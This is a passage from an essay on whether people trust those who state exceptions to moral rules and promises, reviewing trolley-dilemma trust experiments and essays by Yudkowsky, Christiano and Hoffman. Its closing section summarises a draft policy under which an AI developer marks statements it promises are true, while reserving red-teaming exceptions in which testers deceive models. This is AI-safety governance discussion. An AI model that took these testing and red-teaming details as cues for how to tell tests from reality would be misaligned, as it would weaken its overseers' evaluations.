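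Capraro and Kuilder found almost the reverse in *To Know or Not to Know?* (2016). Their observers expected people who looked at the payoffs to behave selfishly, but those who looked were not more selfish. In the other experiment, observers had a basis for suspicion but barely acted on it. People can look for reasons unrelated to selfishness, such as curiosity. When more than two thirds of participants look even while someone is watching, looking can't identify an unusually calculating minority.

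Engeler and Raihani also let some participants check how much their help would benefit the other person, and let others check how much a punishment would hurt a player who had kept everything. Observers sent slightly more of their money to punishers who checked this harm (48.5 per cent) than to those who didn't (45.5 per cent). That would fit with wanting people to weigh harm to others, but the difference could have been chance. Observers also didn't clearly prefer punishers who hadn't checked what punishing would cost themselves. Any dislike of calculation may therefore apply to some good deeds and not to promises or duties in general.

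The clearest difference was in how much helpers returned, but even that would not have changed the decision of an observer who wanted to make money. The experimenters tripled the money sent, so an observer came out ahead if the participant returned more than a third of the total. Each £1 sent to a helper brought back about £1.46 if he hadn't checked the cost of helping and £1.31 if he had. Each £1 sent to someone who refused to help brought back only 47p if he hadn't checked and 64p if he had. The observer should therefore have trusted helpers and not refusers, whether or not they had checked.

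The envelope game makes its most distinctive prediction when a temptation is rare, large and hidden, and giving in to it would badly hurt the partner. These experiments don't test that case, since helping never cost more than 10p. When even calculating partners are worth trusting, the theory gives people little reason to object to calculation, so weak reactions at these stakes don't refute it. The theory does give Ruth a good reason to replace a driver who phones round every Saturday, but the experiments give her much less reason to turn down a borrower for asking what the loan would cost him before agreeing to it.

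## Experiments on trust in people who allow exceptions to moral rules

When a driver tells Ruth that he would leave her flowers at the roadside to help an injured cyclist, he admits that one of his duties can give way to something else. Psychologists have studied how people react to such admissions, but nearly always with rules that protect everyone, such as the rule against killing. In their experiments, a participant learns whether a stranger would break such a rule for a good enough reason, and then decides how much money to entrust to him. The stranger has promised the participant nothing. So the results are relevant to Ruth's driver only if people react similarly to "I would kill one person to save five" and "I would break my promise to you to save someone else".

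### A man on a footbridge

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used a well-known case from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Adam is standing on a footbridge over the track next to a very large stranger, and he can save the five only by pushing the stranger off so that his body stops the trolley. Participants read other people's opinions on what Adam should do. One person said he should push, because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". Another said he shouldn't, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Philosophers call the first answer consequentialist or utilitarian, because it is based only on results, and the second deontological, because it is based on the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

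The researchers measured trust with a trust game like the last stage of the cost-checking experiments. A participant gets 30 cents and can send any part of it to a partner, who receives a multiple of that amount and decides how much to give back.

In the first version, 219 participants playing for imaginary money sent 63 per cent of it to a partner who had refused to endorse the killing, but only 40 per cent to one who had accepted it. They also expected the refuser to return more (43 per cent against 24), and four in five preferred to play with him. But each participant had judged both partners and might have guessed that the researchers were looking for a difference. So Everett and colleagues ran the game again for real money with 144 participants, each paired with only one partner. Those paired with the refuser sent 59 per cent of their 30 cents, while those paired with the other partner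 sent 40 per cent, or about six cents less.

Another experiment tested whether people trust someone who would break a moral rule more if he says he found the choice difficult. The 292 participants met a partner who described his choice as either very easy or very difficult. They rated a partner who accepted the killing as more moral if he had found the choice difficult, and they also ranked him higher as a possible partner. But they didn't send him significantly more money. Everett and colleagues could not tell whether the money was a noisier measure or whether people act differently from how they rate. A borrower who tells Ruth that it would break his heart to default might improve her opinion of him and still not get the loan.

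### Exceptions that cost no trust

Everett and colleagues tried several dilemmas. If people distrusted anyone who would bend a rule, they should trust the partner who accepted the killing less in every one. In the trapdoor case, Adam flips a switch to drop the large man onto the track instead of pushing him. In the switch case, he diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. In the soldier case, an enemy trap has caught a soldier by the leg and his leader can't free him. The soldier begs not to be left behind, because the enemy will torture him to death. The leader could kill him first by stabbing him in the heart.

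| Case | Participants who would accept the killing | Sent to a partner who refused it | Sent to a partner who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 27% | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 28% | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 39% | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 73% | 53% | 59% |
| Soldier | 75% | 51% | 64% |

The difference in the switch case could be due to chance. In a larger experiment with 740 people, participants who read the switch case again sent similar amounts to both partners, and those who read the footbridge case still sent more to the refuser. In the soldier case, participants sent more to the partner who allowed the exception, even though they rated the man who refused to kill the soldier as more moral. Their moral ratings again did not match the amounts they sent.

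Everett and colleagues concluded that people trust those who respect others' claims, and that rigid rule-following earns trust only when it is a sign of that respect. The man on the footbridge is safe until Adam decides to use his body to stop the trolley. The worker on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the others, and all six were already in the trolley's possible path. The soldier seems to want his leader to kill him, so killing him may not disregard his claims.

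The soldier hadn't explicitly said what he wanted, however, and the partner who accepted the killing had argued that it reduced suffering, which a consequentialist could also say. A final experiment with 454 participants therefore made the soldier's wishes explicit. In one version he pleads "Please, kill me", and in the other "Please, don't kill me". Some partners said that killing was acceptable if it reduced overall suffering, others that killing was just wrong, and others that the leader had a duty to respect the soldier's wishes.

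Participants sent more to partners whose answer matched the soldier's wishes, whether he wanted to live or die, and rated them as more moral and more trustworthy. The effect came from the roughly 71 per cent of participants who themselves thought the leader should do as the soldier asked. When a partner's answer matched the soldier's wishes, participants treated him much the same whether he had mentioned suffering, the wrongness of killing or the leader's duty.

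This is surprising if people judge a man by the principle he states. Someone who thinks it acceptable to kill whenever that reduces overall suffering would also kill a soldier who begged to live, if the torture ahead was bad enough. Participants who read the version in which the soldier wanted to die seem to have overlooked this. Hobbes assumed that allies would infer from a man's doctrine what he might do to them, but these participants apparently judged him by the case they read.

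Participants thought better of a partner who refused to kill the soldier when he begged to die than of one who would kill him when he begged to live, but they sent both partners similar amounts of money. Everett and colleagues took the ratings to show that people consider a partner's reasons once he ignores someone's wishes. But the partners also differed in whether they would kill the soldier, and most people think killing a man against his will is worse than declining to kill him, whatever the reasons given.

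The soldier who asks to die resembles Ruth when she phones Tom on Friday and tells him not to come, because both waive a right. People can usually waive their own rights, and a partner who waits for them to do so hasn't claimed the power to decide when other people's protection ends. The partner who would push a man off a bridge has claimed that power, because he alone judges when his exception applies and the man he harms has no say.

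### Trusting people who agree

The second column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people may just trust those who share their opinion. The more participants would accept a killing themselves, the more they trusted a partner who accepted it.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found strong evidence for this. They wrote 32 versions of a story about a doctor at a military hospital. Gas is leaking into a room with three or ten patients who can't leave, and the ventilation system would send it into another room where a single soldier is on guard. The versions differed in whether the gas was deadly, whether the doctor had caused the leak, and whether the doctor had to press a button to start the ventilation or to stop it. Each of the 930 participants whose data they analysed played trust games with eight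 partners who had answered different versions. Participants had 10 credits to send in each game.

Participants who would have sacrificed the guard sent about 2.7 credits more to partners who agreed with them than to partners who didn't. Those who would have refused sent about 1.5 credits more to other refusers. Since most participants would have sacrificed the guard, partners who accepted the sacrifice received more on average, the reverse of the footbridge result. Details of the story mattered much less. For example, when the sacrifice saved ten patients instead of three, participants who would make it increased their preference for partners who agreed by only about half a credit. Whether harming the guard was a means of saving the patients or a side effect made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people distrust those who would use others as tools.

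Bostyn and colleagues suggest that the soldier case may follow the same pattern, because most people favour killing him in that case. Everett and colleagues had argued against an explanation based on majority opinion. They wrote that 88 per cent of participants thought it right to kill the soldier who asked to die, yet participants still preferred a partner who refused to one who agreed. But in their results, the partner who would kill was answering the version where the soldier begs to live, so the comparison can't show that people prefer a partner who holds the minority view about the same case.

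Agreement explains only part of whom people trust. In the 2016 footbridge experiments, participants who would have pushed the man themselves mostly showed no preference for partners who agreed with them. In the version with imaginary money, they even expected a partner who refused to push to return more. Everett and colleagues suggest that such people have two preferences, one for partners like themselves and one for people who refuse to kill, and that these cancel out. In a pilot study by Bostyn and colleagues, however, people who would push trusted others who would push. In their main experiment, participants gave their own answer after each of the eight games, which may have made agreement seem more important than it would in ordinary life.

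If agreement matters even half as much as this, Ruth's reaction to an exception should depend on whether she would make it herself. She would probably stop for an injured cyclist too, so a driver who tells her he would stop loses little of her trust. A driver who says he would take a better offer may keep the trust only of people who would do the same.

### Duties to one person and the good of many

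Ruth worries that her borrower will find something better to do with the money when it is due, not that he will push someone off a bridge. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, came closer to testing that worry by separating two things that consequentialists accept: harming someone to help a larger number, and impartial help, which means giving no special weight to one's own family and friends.

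In one of their stories, a woman called Amy can give $500 to her grandson, whose car needs fixing, or to a charity that vaccinates children against polio. One partner said she should give it to the charity, because the happiness it would bring was "more important than any duties she has to her grandson". This is the closest any of these studies comes to an override condition, because the partner says that something else outweighs Amy's duties to her grandson, without denying that she has them.

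In an experiment with 953 people, participants who read this story, or a similar one about spending a weekend with a lonely mother or rebuilding flooded houses, sent the partner about 18.5 of their 30 cents whichever answer he had given. But they thought he was much less loyal if he had put strangers first (4.5 against 5.95 on a seven-point scale), and that he would make a worse friend and spouse. With stories about killing, participants sent 20.1 cents to a partner who rejected the killing and 17.2 to one who accepted it.

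A second game, the prisoner's dilemma, gave similar results. Each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Among 485 participants, 73 per cent cooperated with a partner who had refused a killing and 57 per cent with one who had accepted it. In the grandson case, 71 per cent cooperated with the partner who put family first and 72 per cent with the one who put strangers first.

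Ruth still has reason to worry about a borrower who would give her money to a vaccination charity. The borrower owes her something that he doesn't owe everyone else, which puts her in the grandson's position. The participants, by contrast, were strangers to their partners, so an impartial partner owed them no more than he owed anyone else, and they had nothing to lose from his impartiality. Participants who imagined their partner as a friend or spouse were in a position similar to Ruth's, and they rated an impartial partner lower.

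The 2018 results also weaken the original finding a little. The stories about killing included the footbridge case and one in which a researcher could find a vaccine by injecting her lab assistants with substances, though someone would die. The gap in money sent came only from the vaccine story. Everett and colleagues suspected that people who take online surveys had seen the footbridge case too many times. If so, the amount people send in the best-known case depends on how familiar they are with it.

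### Whether the refusers deserve it

In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a recorded conversation, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Crockett about this research. He could see why someone who judges by results looks untrustworthy, since such a person might decide to break the rule when dealing with you. But he was puzzled about whether people were responding to "deontology or trustworthiness", because being wired to like people who follow rules did not seem to him the same as being wired to like people who can be trusted. Crockett answered that we can't observe other people's thoughts, so we infer how trustworthy they are from what they say and do, including whether they favour a fixed morality over a more flexible one.

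On that answer, people take rule-following as a sign of trustworthiness, correctly or not. But some of the money they sent may not reflect an inference about trustworthiness. In the 2018 trust game the experimenters doubled whatever participants sent, so participants broke even only if their partner returned half of what he received. On average, participants expected refusers in the killing stories to return about 38 per cent, and the others about 31 per cent. Anyone who believed that and wanted to make money should have sent nothing, yet participants sent well over half of what they had on average. They may have been partly rewarding an answer they approved of.

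Everett and colleagues suggested why the clue might be accurate. A man who says dishonesty is always wrong will look like a hypocrite if someone catches him cheating, while a man with a flexible morality can argue that his case was an exception. Honest people lose nothing by endorsing the strict rule, so those who avoid it may be the ones who expect to need an excuse. The same reasoning applied in Case B, where opportunists used an exception for emergencies as an excuse. But this explanation works only if people choose their moral opinions with future excuses in mind, and few people can have done so when asked about a trolley problem.

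Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*, repeated the original research and confirmed that people trust those who refuse to kill. FORRT's entry on *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records their replication as successful. Bostyn and Roets also compared how refusers and people willing to kill behaved, although only in games for imaginary money. Refusers were no more trustworthy in a trust game, but they cooperated more in a public goods game, in which four players each decide how much to put into a fund that benefits them all.

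In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) report a trust game played for real money. One player could keep 20 cents or send it to a partner, who then received 60 cents and chose how much to return. Participants sent 69.2 per cent of the money to partners who had refused to drop a man through a trapdoor, and 57.7 per cent to partners who had accepted doing so. Those who had refused returned 33.2 per cent of the 60 cents, or 19.9 cents, and those who had accepted returned 34.4 per cent, or 20.6 cents. A player who sent 20 cents could therefore expect about 20 cents back from either kind of partner, so players gained nothing by trusting refusers more.

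Only 72 people made the decision to return money, too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups. The reported percentages for sending money differ by 11.5 points, but the statistical test in the same paper puts the gap at 21. Capraro and colleagues confirmed the percentages in a correction the following year. With about 84 people in each group, a gap of 11.5 points in a yes-or-no choice could easily arise by chance.

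A second experiment by Capraro and colleagues used a simpler measure, in which one player divides 20 cents with a stranger who has no say. Observers guessed that refusers would give away 30 per cent and the others 24 per cent. Refusers actually gave 22 per cent and the others 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2018 prisoner's dilemma experiment, participants who had themselves given the consequentialist answer were, if anything, more cooperative. About 77 per cent of them cooperated, compared with 64 per cent of the rest, who often declined to cooperate with a partner they disapproved of.

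So refusers are trusted more than they have earned, at least by strangers who meet them once with a few cents at stake. They might still be better partners in long relationships, where duties to particular people matter more. People's answers to imaginary trolley dilemmas may also be a poor guide to how they behave in any situation. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets let participants believe that they could redirect an electric shock from five mice to one, and found that their answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did. By contrast, Dickinson reports in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) that people's answers to imaginary trolley cases did predict their choices four or five years later in a task where other participants' earnings were at stake. If that holds up, others can learn something about when people would use an exception from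 what they say about it, but Ruth still couldn't learn from it whether such people repay loans.

### Promises that come with exceptions

Ruth would learn more from an experiment in which partners made promises, some with exceptions and some without. Researchers have run many trust games with promises, varying whether the partners can talk beforehand, whether a partner volunteers his promise or makes it at the other player's request, and how many days pass before he has to keep it. But no experiment published by late 2026 seems to have varied whether the promise contains a stated exception, or whether the partner names in advance an excuse for breaking it.

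The closest evidence comes from the game show *Golden Balls*, where contestants who attached conditions to their promises to split the money were less likely to keep them. Because the contestants chose their own words, their behaviour shows what sort of contestant attaches a condition, but not how much trust an honest contestant would lose by attaching one.

An experiment could separate the effect of stating an exception from the effect of what that choice reveals about a person. Suppose each partner in a trust game draws a card before deciding how much money to return, and returning money costs him extra if the card is red. Before the draw, he sends the other player either "I will return half" or "I will return half unless I draw a red card". If the experimenters assigned the messages at random and told everyone so, the message would not be evidence of the partner's character, and any difference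 in the money partners received would come from the wording. If partners chose their own messages, researchers could also check whether those who mentioned the red card returned less, and whether the other players had expected them to.

It is hard to predict from the footbridge experiments how people would react to stated exceptions to a promise. Someone who hears such an exception may react more strongly than a participant who learns that her partner would push a man off a bridge, because she is the one who would lose by it. But she may also react less strongly, because nearly everyone expects promises to have exceptions, whereas a stranger's approval of pushing a man to his death would surprise almost anyone. When Tom tells Ruth that he won't come on Saturday if his daughter is ill, Ruth would have assumed that already.

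## The case for saying openly when one would break one's word

Some recent writers argue that a trustworthy person should be willing to tell others when he would lie to them or break his word. Hobbes, as Hoekstra reads him, held nearly the opposite view, that a man who thinks covenant-breaking reasonable goes wrong only when he lets people know. Most of the recent writers lean towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and this gives them a particular reason to worry about trust. As Liberman notes, critics have long doubted whether such a theory can explain why people should keep promises when breaking them would do more good. If Ruth knows that her borrower holds this theory, she already suspects that he has exceptions, and his silence about them won't reassure her.

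### Prices and bindings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, asked in *Prices or Bindings?* (2008) whether a large enough benefit can justify breaking an ethical rule, or whether the rule binds regardless. One of his examples is Knut Haukelid, who broke a rule for a very large benefit when he helped to sink a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme in 1944, killing eighteen people. Yudkowsky also notes that people break rules for much less, citing a man who left bagels in offices beside a cashbox and found that about one in nine went unpaid for. He doubted that it would be enough to persuade people to hold out for a larger benefit before breaking a rule.

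Yudkowsky imagines a serial killer who confesses to a priest that he has killed six people and plans to kill more. He thinks the priest should not tell the police. The killer came only because he trusted the seal of the confessional, the Catholic rule that a priest may never reveal what he hears in confession. If the killer had expected an exception for murderers, he would have stayed away, and the priest would have had no chance to talk him out of killing again. The killer also knows that a psychiatrist might be tempted to break confidentiality "just this once".

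The case for an absolute seal of confession depends on how few killers would confess without it. In a made-up example, twenty killers who each plan one more murder would confess under an absolute seal, and priests would dissuade five of them. If priests made a known exception and reported such men, perhaps two would still confess, and the police would stop both. The absolute seal therefore prevents three more murders. Yet once a killer has confessed, reporting him would certainly stop him, while a priest who kept silent would have only a one in four chance of dissuading him. So priests who decided case by case would report every killer, and killers would learn to stay away. But if six of the twenty still confessed despite the exception, it would save more lives than the absolute seal.

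Many American states require therapists to act when a patient seriously threatens someone, and therapists commonly tell new patients this. Patients still confide in them about nearly everything else. Announcing an exception to a promise of confidentiality can therefore leave trust in the rest of the promise intact, although it probably keeps some people who might make such threats away from therapy.

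Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to cases where humanity's survival is at stake. The philosopher Fichte reportedly said that he would not break his word even to save humanity, and one critic accused him of caring more about his own righteousness than about everyone else's survival. Yudkowsky defends the remark. Suppose a man says in confidence that he will release a germ tomorrow that will kill everyone. If he would confess only to someone who would keep the secret, a person who would break it never learns of the plan. Yudkowsky doesn't think it obvious that the listener should betray him. He adds that if others can guess that someone would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they will stop believing him then.

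The argument is much weaker if the listener can fool his visitor. A man who swore secrecy and then called the police would save humanity, so he has a strong reason to swear convincingly. The visitor can work this out, and so has little reason to believe the oath. Yudkowsky accepts that a person has to appear trustworthy as well as be trustworthy, and suggests that brain scans might one day prove it. The priest can already offer better evidence than an oath, because his church would condemn him for talking, whatever his reason.

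Readers took up this weakness in *Seq rerun prices or bindings*, a later discussion of the essay. One suggested that Yudkowsky would keep his word only to people rational enough to predict what he would do. Another pointed out that nobody could then be sure of being in that group, since people who aren't clever enough often think they are. A hidden exception for the naive therefore gives everyone who suspects it a reason to worry. One participant also refused to add "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise, because doing so would weaken oaths too much. He thought that someone who has made a stupid promise has to choose between acting stupidly and acting dishonourably.

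### Telling people when one would lie

Ten years later, in *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky wrote that he tries never to say anything literally false, but that he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic. Refusing to answer would not help, because the Gestapo would search the house. Refusing also works badly among friends. If he had hidden a fugitive last night and told a friend that he could neither confirm nor deny what he had been doing, she would learn something from that answer unless he also gave it after every ordinary evening.

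Yudkowsky therefore proposed a code with two parts. A person should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person normally is. And when someone asks in what circumstances they would lie, they should answer with complete honesty. He calls the second requirement meta-honesty.

Suppose a man tells a friend who knows when he would lie that he stayed at home last night. She can rule out a trip to the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that, and a secret date, because he would have declined to answer. But he might have been hiding a marijuana seller from the police, since he would lie to protect someone's freedom. She knows which conclusions she can safely draw, even though she doesn't know where he was.

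Tom could treat promises the same way. He would keep his word as reliably as Ruth's most reliable friend. If she asked when he would break it, he would tell her the truth, but he wouldn't have to list the exceptions every time he offered to carry a box.

Since a person could also lie about when he would lie, the code needs a rule without exceptions. Yudkowsky's rule is that someone may decline a hypothetical question or answer a more general one, but may never answer it falsely. He admits that this could go badly for him if a Gestapo officer who had read the essay questioned him at gunpoint, but he never expects to meet one. Although he allows exceptions to "don't lie", he can keep this rule without exception because it would so rarely do him much harm.

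The code also forbids using hypothetical questions to find out what someone has done. If Ruth has lost her keys and asks Tom whether he would lie about taking a friend's keys, he should decline to answer even if he doesn't have them, so that his refusal doesn't reveal whether he does. This protects innocent people from interrogation, but Ruth will learn least about Tom's exceptions when she is most suspicious of him.

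Yudkowsky warned that the code might do harm because, in his view, people give little weight to a rule unless someone calls it absolute. He cites a novel in which a mentor teaches his pupil never to kill. When the pupil kills someone, the mentor explains that he had only wanted him to hesitate until duty left him no choice. If he had said so at the start, the pupil might not have hesitated for long. Yudkowsky thinks people therefore insist that a rule has no exceptions, and avoid discussing the ones they accept, to get others to follow the more flexible rule they really want. He gives no experimental evidence for this, but if he is right, a borrower who names an exception could weaken his own resolve as well as Ruth's confidence in him.

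He also insisted that the code requires a person to be ready to defend each exception in public, as a case in which even an unusually honest person ought to lie. Being willing to admit it when asked is not enough. A borrower who says he would default to pay for a better holiday has been candid, but he could hardly defend that to Ruth's friends.

Readers can miss this condition even though Yudkowsky put it in capital letters. In a review of the essay, Pace (2019) recalls first thinking it meant that people could lie if they were open about it. Pace came to value the idea but thought it was too hard to explain to work as a shared rule. If a group knew the word "meta-honesty" but not the details, someone who announced "I'm not honest, but I'm meta-honest" would seem to be telling everyone that honesty was now optional. People who declined to answer questions, as the code requires, would look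 evasive to anyone who had understood the code differently.

*Reflections on 4 years of meta honesty* (2025) describes one person's attempt to follow the code strictly. Hardly anyone asked when the writer would lie, and those who did were mostly curious about wild hypotheticals such as murder. On about four occasions, people clearly believed the writer more because of the policy. The writer valued its known benefits at less than a thousand dollars, the biggest being that it broke habits such as inventing excuses for being late. When people hesitated to rely on the writer, they usually doubted the writer's competence or knowledge, and a reputation for honesty couldn't resolve those doubts.

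The writer found it surprisingly hard to predict what they would do in situations they had never faced, and worried about having given a wrong answer years earlier. They therefore gave noncommittal answers, which were less useful. One person's experience among friends who already liked the idea is limited evidence, but anyone who states an exception has the same difficulty. Tom may sincerely tell Ruth that he would never abandon her for a concert, then find that he would when someone offers him a ticket.

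### Deciding as if the other person had known

Under Yudkowsky's code, Ruth learns about Tom's exceptions only if she asks. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a rule under which Tom would decide as if she knew about them, even if she never asked. Christiano aims to choose the act with the best consequences, while pretending that choosing an act causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who would choose it. When he considers breaking a promise, he therefore counts the bad consequences of the other person having known that he would break it under these conditions.

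Suppose Ruth's borrower uses her £80 to buy tools, and would be £40 better off at the end of the year after repaying her £100. Ruth would gain £20, so the repaid loan would produce £60 of benefit in total. When the debt falls due, he learns that a vaccination charity could do £150 worth of good with the £100. If he counts everyone's interests equally and looks only at what happens next, defaulting does £50 more good than repaying.

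Christiano's rule requires him to imagine that Ruth knew a year ago that he would default. She would have kept her £80, he would have had no tools, and the £60 of benefit would never have existed. When he subtracts that £60 from the £50, defaulting comes out £10 worse than repaying.

If the charity could do £200 worth of good, the same subtraction would favour defaulting. But Christiano says that he decides as if he did not yet know whether the other person would trust him. If Ruth had refused the loan, the borrower would have had no £100 to give away. A borrower who decides this way should therefore compare a repaid loan, worth £60, with no loan, worth nothing. He will then repay however good the charity is.

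The rule still permits some breaches. Suppose the borrower would default only if his daughter needed an urgent operation, which happens to one borrower in fifty, and that otherwise he has a 95 per cent chance of repaying. If Ruth had known this, she would have put his chance of repaying at 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. That is above her threshold of 0.8, so she would still have lent him the money, though her average gain would have been £13.10 instead of £15. If his daughter then needs the operation and it matters far more than £100, he can spend the money on it. The same argument wouldn't justify giving the money to charity, because there is always a good charity to give to, and a man who would default for that reason would default on every loan.

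The rule comes close to permitting only breaches the agent could have announced beforehand and still reached the agreement. Christiano says it basically means behaving as he would want to claim to behave. But the agent still has to imagine how the other person would react, and a borrower who needs money may easily persuade himself that Ruth would have lent it anyway. He could find out by telling her about the exception before she decides.

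Christiano openly denies that his word is inviolable. He tries to do what he says, but he weighs a promise like any other consideration. He would probably also lie if declining to answer a question would reveal something he wanted to hide. He thinks that consequentialists who call their word inviolable have adopted a rule that is too demanding, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He thinks the rule is also too weak, because an ally who considers himself bound only by the literal content of his words is only slightly more useful than one without scruples.

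Christiano's rule also applies to secret breaches, so it is a kind of answer to the silent Foole. People form expectations about someone from his record, his manner, their experience of similar people and their guesses about how he thinks. Christiano argues that each of these gives that person some reason to act as though others knew what he would do. He also expects people to react more strongly to well-hidden misconduct. He thinks that if the chance of discovery is 5 per cent instead of 50, discovery may change people's opinion of the person about ten times as much.

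This would change the earlier calculation about exclusion, in which the borrower gained £50 on average by halving his chance of discovery. If halving that chance also doubled his loss if discovered, he would gain nothing by hiding the default better.

One commenter objected that people can't judge how likely a wrongdoer thought he was to be caught, so their reactions can't follow the odds this closely. That is probably true of small differences in the odds, but most people do think worse of a thief who planned for months to avoid detection. Six years after writing the essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it, but no longer regarded good consequences as the most important justification for such principles. He had also become reluctant to retaliate against people who wronged him unless they had agreed to that possibility, for example by putting down a deposit.

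### "Whatever happens"

Another objection is that such openness would make people trust a friend less. A commenter on *Integrity for consequentialists* pointed out that we tell our friends we will be there for them whatever happens, and everyone understands that this has limits. Almost anyone would report a friend who turned out to be a serial killer intent on killing again. But suppose someone instead said he would be there unless his support would probably cause the loss of more than five years of healthy life in total, across everyone affected. His friends would find this so odd that they would wonder whether he understood friendship.

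Christiano replied that "whatever happens" is straightforward if the speaker means what the listener will take him to mean. He also denied that his rule recommends the odd sentence, since anyone applying the rule has to consider how people would react to it. This is a good answer when both friends have the same limits in mind. But if the listener assumes that only something like murder would end the friendship, and the speaker would actually leave over a bankruptcy, the promise misleads him. A third commenter suggested following the ordinary standards of decent behaviour unless you say ahead of time that you won't. Under that rule, the speaker can leave out the exception for serial killers but has to mention the one for bankruptcy.

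The commenter's example also combines frankness with a low threshold for breaking one's word. A man who says he would abandon a friend to save strangers five years of healthy life is admitting to much more than a willingness to report a killer. If he had said "I'll stand by you through anything short of murder", he would also have stated an exception, but his friend would probably have been touched.

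### Whose opinion should count

Ben Hoffman (not the Hoffman of the envelope game) argues that Christiano's rule gives other people's opinions too much power. In *Taking integrity literally* (2017), he considers someone deciding whether to hide Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If this person chooses as though everyone will learn from his choice what kind of person he is, he has to count his Nazi neighbours' disapproval as a reason against hiding them. Christiano had answered that the person need only imagine the neighbours knowing that he would behave subversively if he were a dissident. Hoffman replies that being known for even that was dangerous, because the Nazis punished people who seemed to think for themselves. A violent enough gang could therefore make someone who followed the rule give up any principle, by treating his doing so as proof of his integrity.

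This exaggerates how easily the rule gives way. A consequentialist would weigh the neighbours' good opinion against a family's lives, and the lives would normally count for far more. But Hoffman thinks the neighbours' disappointment should have almost no moral weight, however much practical danger it brings, and Christiano's rule provides no way to exclude it.

For promises, a natural restriction is for someone to pretend only that the people they have made commitments to would know what they chose. A borrower would still have to consider Ruth, but the man could ignore the Nazis. He never undertook to help his neighbours catch fugitives, so they are not relying on any commitment of his. The restriction wouldn't solve every case, because an official who had sworn loyalty to the regime would still have to consider what it expected of him.

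Hoffman's own solution is to rely less on calculation. He thinks people are bad at working out on the spot whether they are dealing with friends or enemies, and do better with principles that fit how the people around them usually behave. For the same reason, he says, an honest person who finds a murderer at the door might slam it or shout before thinking to lie, and shouldn't try to get quicker at thinking of lies for so rare an occasion.

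### Whether consequentialists should bind themselves

Some consequentialists go further and argue that people like them should acquire real moral constraints, which they would not reconsider whenever breaking them seemed to have better results. Suppose a patient is choosing between two equally good surgeons in a city short of transplant organs. Neither surgeon would kill her to save several other people. One finds the idea unthinkable, while the other has concluded that discovery would do too much damage. Most patients would prefer the first, because the second might one day underestimate the risk of discovery, or correctly see that there was none. Someone who keeps promises only because it has good results is like the second surgeon. Even if he follows Christiano's rule today, he might later hear an argument that persuades him to drop it.

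*What Deontological Bars?* uses the name "constraint consequentialists" for people who try to improve the world but accept some hard rules about how. One such rule forbids assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones. Without it, every leader would face constant attempts, because some gun owner always believes that the current leader's policies are terrible. If only one gun owner in ten million thought an assassination justified, a country with eighty million gun owners would have eight would-be assassins, whether its leader was good or bad, and each of them might have reasoned carefully about the consequences.

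The second surgeon could pretend to find killing unthinkable. The argument for real constraints therefore assumes, like Gauthier's, that other people can partly see someone's motives, and it has some of the same difficulties. Its defenders have said little about how a person could acquire an aversion that he couldn't later reason himself out of, or how he could prove that he had done so. Complete openness might even count against him. A surgeon would lose some patients if he told them he had trained himself to find killing patients unthinkable because patients like that in a surgeon.

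A constraint will also sometimes prevent an act that would have done great good, and its defenders accept that the benefits of trust won't always outweigh this loss. But a borrower could avoid both an absolute rule and a fresh calculation when repayment is due by telling Ruth in advance about the one or two emergencies in which he would default, and then refusing to add to the list.

### An AI company that lists its exceptions

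Companies that develop AI may soon want their models to believe them, but testers routinely lie to models to see how they behave in invented situations, and developers control much of what models see and believe. A model that receives a sincere offer of some benefit in return for its help could reasonably suspect another test. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out rules that a company could adopt to make such offers believable. Forethought presents the policy as a rough draft and calls the imaginary company MAGMA.

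MAGMA would put its most important statements between special markers, called honesty tags, and would commit to never intentionally deceiving a model with anything inside them. The commitment would have two exceptions. The first is the text a model initially learns from. Some of it may contain the tags next to false statements, for example in online discussions of the policy, and removing these would give the model a distorted picture. The second is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Testers may put false statements inside the tags if the model has to withstand any input and MAGMA cannot filter the tags out of what people send it. MAGMA would have to train any such model thoroughly not to treat the tags as a sign of truth.

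That training makes the second exception much easier to accept, because the affected models would have learned not to rely on the tags. If a company simply reserved the right to lie inside the tags when testing required it, the tags would be worthless to every model. But Forethought concedes that some inputs might make a model forget the warning, and MAGMA could still test the model with false offers when that happened.

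Forethought found it hard to decide how much MAGMA should commit to. So little is known about future AI systems that the company might come to regret almost any firm commitment, and breaking one would damage the trust it was meant to build. Weak commitments carry less of this risk, but people might think MAGMA would do nothing beyond them. Its employees might also treat them as permission to do anything within the stated limits, much as Pace feared that people would treat meta-honesty as permission to lie.

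Forethought's response is to commit to some parts of the policy more firmly than others, and to specify what it would take to change the less firm ones. The draft doesn't yet say which parts are which, though Forethought strongly recommends that any real policy should. Compensation is one of the less firm parts. MAGMA "intends" to compensate AI systems for harms they suffer by helping it, especially if it deceived them, but only if it can do so without significantly harming its other interests. It would keep copies of the models it had deployed and records of the tests in which it had deceived them, so that it could compensate them later.

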